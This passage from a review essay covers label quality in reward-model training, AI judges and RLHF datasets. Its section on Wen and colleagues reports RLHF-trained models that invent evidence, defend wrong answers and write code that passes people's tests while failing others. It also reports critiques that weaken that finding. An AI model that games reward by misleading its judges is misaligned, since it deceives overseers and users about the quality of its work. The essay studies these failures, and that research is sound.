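Later work on the same dataset supports the general idea. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, used one reward model instead of ten and dropped the comparisons with the smallest score gaps instead of reversing any. They had GPT-4 judge 512 comparisons 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest score gaps, compared with 83% on the fifth with the largest. GPT-4 also judged that language models trained on the filtered data did better. *Two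 Minds Better Than One* (2025) likewise reports better results from training a reward model on only the more reliable comparisons than on the full set.

These methods find labels that contradict the general pattern, so they suit random errors. Like Dawid–Skene, they can't find an error that most labellers share. If most labellers favour long answers, all ten reward models will score long answers higher, and the correction will reverse the label of a careful person who chose a short, correct answer. GPT-4's agreement is only weak evidence that a reversal is right, because GPT-4 may also be biased towards long answers. Before reversing labels in bulk, a developer could have experts check a few hundred of the doubtful ones to see whether the short answers were worse.

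### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether training on imperfect judgements teaches a model to persuade people rather than to be right. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program.

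For the story questions, they trained with two reward models, one based on general chatbot preferences and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the people in their pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

They then had 35 freelancers judge the arguments and 10 students judge the programs, without telling them which answers came from the trained model. The freelancers had three minutes for each question, which came with a story of about 5,000 tokens that would take most people at least 15 minutes to read. The students had ten minutes per program.

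| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after training | Wrong answers people accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Training raised people's approval rate for the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the models' accuracy. The trained story model invented statistics and defended wrong choices more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed all the tests people tried but failed others. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's more readable program passed 58%, but people caught the fault only in the untrained model's program.

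*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since weakened this evidence considerably. It found that the original code cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the language model. For about 87% of questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to work out the answer. The reward models never saw the story. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't reward it for doing so, so it could only learn to sound convincing.

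A repeat of the experiment used the general reward model, full stories, a newer Llama model and a prompt that made the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. With the newer model and the original shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The faults in the data therefore explain much of the original result, but the age of the model seems to have mattered too.

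Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. The corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has checked whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. For programming, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. This error is less serious, and they did not retrain that model.

Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, since people with little time can't check a long document either. That is true of some labelling projects, and if the study is read as a model of them, it shows what happens when judges can't check facts at all. But the paper presented its setup as ordinary practice, and most developers would treat missing stories as a bug. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often normal training makes models misleading.

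*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of shopping conversations, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

### Why a reward model's accuracy can mislead

Developers test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. The same people labelled these under the same instructions as the training data, so the test data has the same kinds of errors.

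Random errors in test labels lower the measured accuracy of good reward models and shrink the differences between them. If a reward model picks the truly better answer a share *a* of the time, and random errors reverse a share *e* of the test labels, its measured accuracy is (1 − 2*e*)*a* + *e*, the same formula as for preference rates. With 20% of labels reversed, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, and a perfect model scores 80%.

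Systematic labelling errors can make a worse reward model score higher on a test than a better one. Suppose labellers wrongly chose the longer answer in 20 of 100 test comparisons. A reward model that always picks the better answer would score 80%, while one that repeats the labellers' mistakes would score 100%. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this. Their uncorrected reward model scored higher than their corrected models on the original test labels, but its accuracy fluctuated on labels from GPT-4. They concluded that it had learned the labelling errors.

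Damage to the training data can also go undetected in a test. When Wu flipped 10% of the training labels, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% flipped it stayed above 61%. This is roughly what the derivation predicts, because random flips shrink the gaps between scores but mostly preserve their order, and accuracy depends only on the order. Wu adds that the top score still rose when reward models trained on flipped labels chose from more answers. But the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of 8, so the rise doesn't show whether the answers improved.

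Even a reward model's accuracy on correct labels only roughly predicts the quality of the language model trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer version of the RewardBench test, used different reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced language models of similar quality. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different model families or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

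One reason is that a reward model has to score answers from the model in training, which may differ from the answers in the test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore measures accuracy separately on each kind of answer. It also measures how widely a reward model's scores vary, because a reward model that ranks all answers correctly but scores them nearly the same provides a weak training signal.

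A developer could get a better test by paying experts to label a few hundred comparisons of the newest model's answers and giving them enough time to check the facts. With 500 comparisons, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. That is precise enough to catch a serious shared bias, but not to choose between two similar reward models.

### Would larger and newer models react the same way?

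All these experiments used small models, and several of the models are old:

| Study | Models trained |
|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Llama, 7 billion parameters (2023) |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion (2023) |
| Gao and colleagues | T5, 770 million (2019) |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion (2023) |
| Lin and colleagues | Three models, 3 to 7 billion (2023) |
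| Wu | DeBERTa, 86 million (2021), and Gemma 2, 2 billion (2024) |

Random errors may affect larger models less. It took twice as many flipped labels to halve the score gaps of Wu's larger reward model as it did for the smaller one. But this compares only two models, and their designs differed, so size may not be the reason.

There is less reason to expect larger models to avoid the effects of systematic errors. A more capable reward model can predict labellers' choices more accurately, including the biased ones, and a more capable language model can find more ways to exploit those biases. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models agreed more with users' false beliefs. But a model that can answer correctly can earn reward by doing so, as the newer Llama model did once it had access to the stories.

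### Bad demonstrations

A language model imitates demonstrations directly, without a reward model. Suppose five employees are asked who became king of Holland in 1806, and one names the wrong man. A model that fits these answers perfectly will give the wrong name 20% of the time. If employees instead compared the right answer with the wrong one, and 20% of them chose wrongly, a reward model trained on their choices would still score the right answer higher.

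Developers can reduce such errors by making the model favour its more probable answers. A common setting squares the probabilities and rescales them, which would cut the chance of the wrong name from 20% to about 6%. But most facts appear in only one demonstration, so if the labeller gets one wrong, only what the model learned in pretraining can counteract the mistake.

Labellers' habits, such as copying from the source, are more harmful than isolated mistakes because they recur across many prompts. This may be why removing 80% of the Dolly records improved the models trained on the remainder.

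A correct demonstration can still teach the wrong thing if the model is given less text than the labeller read. Suppose a labeller reads a whole story and supports an answer with a quotation from page nine, but the software gives the model only page one. The model then learns to produce quotations from text it wasn't given. Wen and colleagues reported that their story model invented evidence even before reinforcement learning. This could be the reason, if the researchers also shortened the stories at the imitation stage.

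Length limits can spoil programming demonstrations in a similar way. Chandna and colleagues point out that Wen's programming model could write at most 384 tokens, but some of the sample solutions it was trained to imitate were longer. The model may have learned to write incomplete programs if the researchers cut those solutions off, or programs too long to finish if they left them whole. The published code doesn't include this stage of training, so it is unclear which happened.

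Later training can correct a fault, but only if labellers notice it. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain an invented source after imitation, and the reward model scores those answers 1 point lower than the rest. With β at 0.5, reinforcement learning would cut their share to about 3%. If labellers never check sources, the reward model gives those answers the same score as the rest, and their share stays at 20%.

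## When a small team or an AI judge can replace a large one

A developer may hire thousands of labellers because it needs many labels or because it needs many kinds of people. The first reason has weakened, because models can learn to follow instructions from surprisingly few demonstrations and AI judges can produce millions of comparisons. A varied group of people is harder to replace.

### A thousand demonstrations

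In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no comparisons or reinforcement learning. They suspected that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it what style to answer in. If so, varied prompts and consistently good answers matter more than the number of demonstrations.

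LIMA's researchers wrote 200 of the answers and took 50 examples from an existing dataset. The other 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers took highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person. The small team therefore relied on a very large number of unpaid contributors, who had already written the answers and voted on them.

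Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4. These percentages include ties, so they preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 Alpaca demonstrations. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts themselves. They had split into two groups, one to write training prompts and the other to write test prompts, but admitted that the groups had been in close contact.

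In separate tests on a smaller model, with ChatGPT as the scorer, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the model's score by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no difference to the score.

A small dataset can easily leave something out. LIMA's dataset contained no conversations, and the model lost track within three exchanges in six out of ten test conversations. Adding just 30 conversations to the dataset cut its failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46, but somebody had to notice the gap first. The dataset also had only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and the model responded unsafely to four out of ten malicious prompts. For example, it recommended an antihistamine to a user who wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog.

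Later results suggest that human comparisons can improve a model when more demonstrations don't. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 demonstrations, and people preferred its answers to an OpenAI model's 44% of the time. With 52,000 demonstrations, the figure was 41%. Reinforcement learning from human comparisons raised the 10,000-demonstration model's figure to 55%.

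### How an AI judge makes a comparison

Anthropic described an early method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People still compared answers for helpfulness, but a language model compared them for harm:

1. The researchers wrote 16 principles for choosing the less harmful answer.
2. For each comparison, software picked one principle at random and put it in a prompt with the conversation and two answers, marked A and B.
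3. The AI judge gave a probability to each letter.
4. Software rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the reward model trained on them as a soft label.

For example, if the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.15, the label becomes 80–20. That label reflects one model's confidence and may have little to do with how people would split, even though it looks like a tally of human votes.

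*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that training on comparisons made by an AI worked about as well as training on human ones for summarization and for helpful and harmless dialogue.

Models can also replace many of the people who write prompts. *ALMA* (2024) used a model to turn 5,000 prompts into 100 million. Common requests dominated the result, so the researchers sorted the prompts into a million groups and drew each training prompt from a different group. This makes the training prompts more varied, but it can't add a kind of request that the model never produced.

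### Simulated labellers

Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap way to test training methods before paying for human labels. A GPT-4 judge with a single prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but its judgments were too consistent to stand in for theirs. When the researchers trained on human comparisons, answers improved and then got worse as the model exploited the reward model's mistakes. This decline didn't appear with the single-prompt judge, so a developer relying on it might have concluded that much longer training was safe.

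The researchers therefore built 13 simulated labellers from different OpenAI models and prompts, and reversed 25% of their choices at random. With this noise, the decline returned. The researchers measured variability as how often one label differed from the majority of three others:

| Labeller | Variability |
|---|---|
| People | 0.35 |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 simulated labellers | 0.26 |
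| 13 simulated labellers with 25% of choices reversed | 0.43 |

Before the reversals, the simulated labellers matched the majority choice of three people 65% of the time, and another person matched it 66% of the time. The simulated labellers cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for people. They also ranked training methods in almost the same order as people did.

The noise made the simulation realistic but the labels worse for training. A model trained on the noisy labels won 43% of comparisons judged by people, about the same as before training. A model trained on the single GPT-4 judge's labels won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%. Training on GPT-4's labels therefore produced a little over half the improvement of training on human labels, although GPT-4 agreed with people as often as another person would.

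### Forty million comparisons

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Labellers took an average of three minutes per comparison for *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following. At that speed, checking 40 million would keep 1,000 people busy for a year. Liu and colleagues instead had people label a small part and used models for the rest:

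| Stage | What people did | What models did |
|---|---|---|
| First, about 1 million comparisons | Corrected the guidance and labelled a trusted set | Drafted guidance for each comparison and labelled most of them, using similar human-labelled examples |
| Second, the remaining tens of millions | Nothing | Checked the existing labels, then kept, changed or discarded them |

The first stage had eight rounds. In each, the researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For every comparison the model got wrong, software found up to eight similar ones for the AI judges to label. When the model was right, the software found fewer, such as four if the model gave the correct choice a probability of 60% and one if it gave 90%. The researchers thus used the human labels to help select comparisons for the AI judges, as well as to show the judges how to choose.

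In the second stage, one of the reward models checking the labels was trained only on human-verified comparisons. About 26 million comparisons remained after the checks. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The average rose to 88.6 when discarded comparisons were added with their labels reversed, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

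These gains depended on checking the comparisons as well as adding more of them. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons didn't improve on the starting model, while adding checked ones kept helping. Training on about 290,000 checked comparisons, 1.8% of that version's data, was enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

Two further experiments, both limited to the first round, compared ways of checking the data:

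| Who checked the added comparisons | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| AI judges alone | +0.1 |
| People | +2.3 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| People who saw only the conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| People who also had the AI-drafted guidance | +1.1 |
| People with guidance, search engines and AI tools | +3.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that human checking is crucial. But unaided people added only 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference between the datasets used. Most of the gain came when people had to look up facts and could have an AI model run code. A fairer comparison would give an AI judge the same guidance and tools. The results support using a small, well-equipped team more than they support human judgement alone. Some of the public comparisons already had human labels, so the project also benefited from earlier workforces.

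### Sending people only the doubtful comparisons

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to choose which comparisons people should label. GPT-4o first labelled all the comparisons, and the researchers trained the reward model on those labels. Where the reward model strongly contradicted a label, software reversed it. People labelled the next most doubtful comparisons. The researchers then trained a new reward model, repeating each human label several times so that the AI labels didn't outweigh the human ones, and began another round.

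| | Anthropic's dataset | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after people labelled 6–7% | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate of a model trained on AI labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate with randomly placed human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate with human labels on doubtful comparisons | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate with human labels throughout | 55.7% | 60.2% |

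On Anthropic's dataset, human labels on randomly chosen comparisons improved accuracy only about a sixteenth as much as the same number of labels on well-chosen ones. Five rounds of self-correction without any human labels hardly changed the accuracy.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. An AI judge decided the win rates. The human labels came from the existing datasets, so nobody tested whether new labellers would do as well on a stream of difficult cases. An accuracy of 89.6% is also surprisingly high for a dataset on which labellers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, so the test comparisons may have been unusually clear.

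Miranda and colleagues (2025) also send only some comparisons to people. They choose them by predicting which mixture of human and AI labels will produce the best reward model, rather than by looking for doubtful labels. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, apply the idea without people. A reward model that needs little compute scores most answers, and the ones it is uncertain about go to a stronger AI judge that needs more.

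If people check only doubtful labels, they may never see a mistake that the AI judge makes confidently and consistently. Developers can catch such mistakes by also having people label a random sample. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 62% of 100,000 comparisons, and people pick it in only 55% of a random 1,000 of them. If the judge's rate on that sample is also 62%, it favours longer answers by about seven percentage points compared with people, and the developer can correct for that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes research on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones.

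### Agreement among AI judges

Researchers often support an AI judge's labels by showing that other AI judges agree. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, for answers about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They started with 100 questions and reference answers written by experts. Four models answered each question using different sets of legal passages, some of which lacked the information needed. An AI judge assessed all 2,400 answers, and software turned its assessments into 1,220 comparisons.

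When three other AI judges assessed the same answers, 91.7% of the comparisons kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. But 957 of the 1,220 comparisons depended only on whether a model had answered or declined, which is easy to see, and the judges agreed almost perfectly on those. Of the other 263, about 62% kept the same winner.

The judges had most trouble deciding whether the legal passages supported an answer. They gave the same rating 84% of the time, but they rated most answers "fully supported", so kappa was only 0.38. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly reports that raw agreement can overstate how consistent AI judges are, and that the judges agree poorly about cultural sensitivity.

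Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a lawyer would make the same choices, as Franzone and colleagues acknowledge. AI judges may have learned from much of the same text and picked up the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured this with three language models and Jev, a much cheaper model that only picks from a list of permitted answers. The table gives weighted kappas for the seven sets of material with rating scales:

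| Material | AI judges with each other | AI judges with the human label | One person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot replies | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HelpSteer2 answers | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to general questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chat about set topics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
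| Chat in an assigned character | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The AI judges agreed more with each other than with people every time, so a reader who saw only the first column would overestimate how well they matched people. Even so, on four of the six sets with a human comparison, the AI judges matched the average human rating at least as well as one person did.

A second AI judge also caught few of the first one's mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, while independent errors would have matched about half the time. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the human label, and some of those labels may be mistaken. Similarly, in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with people's scores (0.28 and 0.34).

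Shared mistakes matter more when the judge resembles the model it assesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers themselves, which especially favoured models from the judge's own company. In training, such a judge would reward the model for mistakes it already makes.

How closely an AI judge agrees with people also depends on which people it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) tested one AI judge on the 1,600 summaries from SummEval, where experts and crowdworkers each agreed among themselves but not with each other. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with three experts' scores and 0.04 with five crowdworkers' scores. The experts had seen each other's ratings before their second round, so their agreement doesn't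 prove that they were right.

AI judges and people sometimes agree closely. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four AI judges gave 250 answers very similar scores, and four people largely endorsed one judge's verdicts. However, the people saw the verdicts before assessing them, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had scored the answers themselves.

### Cost, speed and bias

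| | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $300 per 1,000 comparisons in AlpacaFarm, or about $800 at *HREF*'s pay and speed | $12 per 1,000 in AlpacaFarm; in 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch paid between 6 cents and about $20 for 5,003 verdicts |
| Speed | About three minutes per comparison | 29 seconds to 105 minutes for all 5,003 verdicts |
| Consistency | Often change their own choices | Usually repeat their choices, including wrong ones |
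| Coverage | Depends on whom the developer hires | Many subjects and languages, but uneven reliability |
| Shared bias | May favour length and confidence | May favour length, and often share errors with other models |

A small team can label enough comparisons to check an AI judge, even if developers can't hire enough people to replace it. For *HREF*, 16 people gave four labels to each of 1,752 comparisons. At three minutes a label, that would take each person about 22 hours.

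### When people are still worth paying for

People are most clearly useful when they know something the model doesn't. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA required labellers to have relevant degrees for science prompts and software engineering experience for code. Zuckerberg made a similar argument for having Meta's engineers write coding tasks. But AI judges can reuse expert work. In the legal study, they used 100 expert reference answers to assess 2,400 responses. This favours having a few experts write reference answers and rubrics over having a large workforce compare responses, as long as the AI judge can apply what the experts write.

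A developer has more reason to use a large group when it wants to learn what users want. An AI judge can predict an average preference, but it can't consent to a policy on religious jokes or report that a joke offended it. A workforce of 40 contractors doesn't represent the public either. To estimate what share of people in one country prefer an answer, to within five percentage points, a developer needs about 400 randomly chosen people. Separate estimates for 20 countries require about 8,000. Each person would have little to label if the developer asked only about subjects on which countries are likely to differ.

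People can also check an AI judge independently, and a few hundred careful labels may be enough to reveal a serious bias. But people have biases too, and they may secretly use a chatbot. Even when a project openly allows AI tools, as Liu and colleagues' did, labellers may adopt the mistakes they are supposed to catch. To check an AI judge, developers need people who assess each answer before seeing any model's assessment and who have time to look up the facts.

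The large AI companies reveal little about how they divide this work. Anthropic's 2026 documents don't include the shares of human and synthetic data or how often people check an AI judge's choices. Continued spending on labellers suggests that developers still find them useful, though some of the money may pay for labels that an AI judge could supply.
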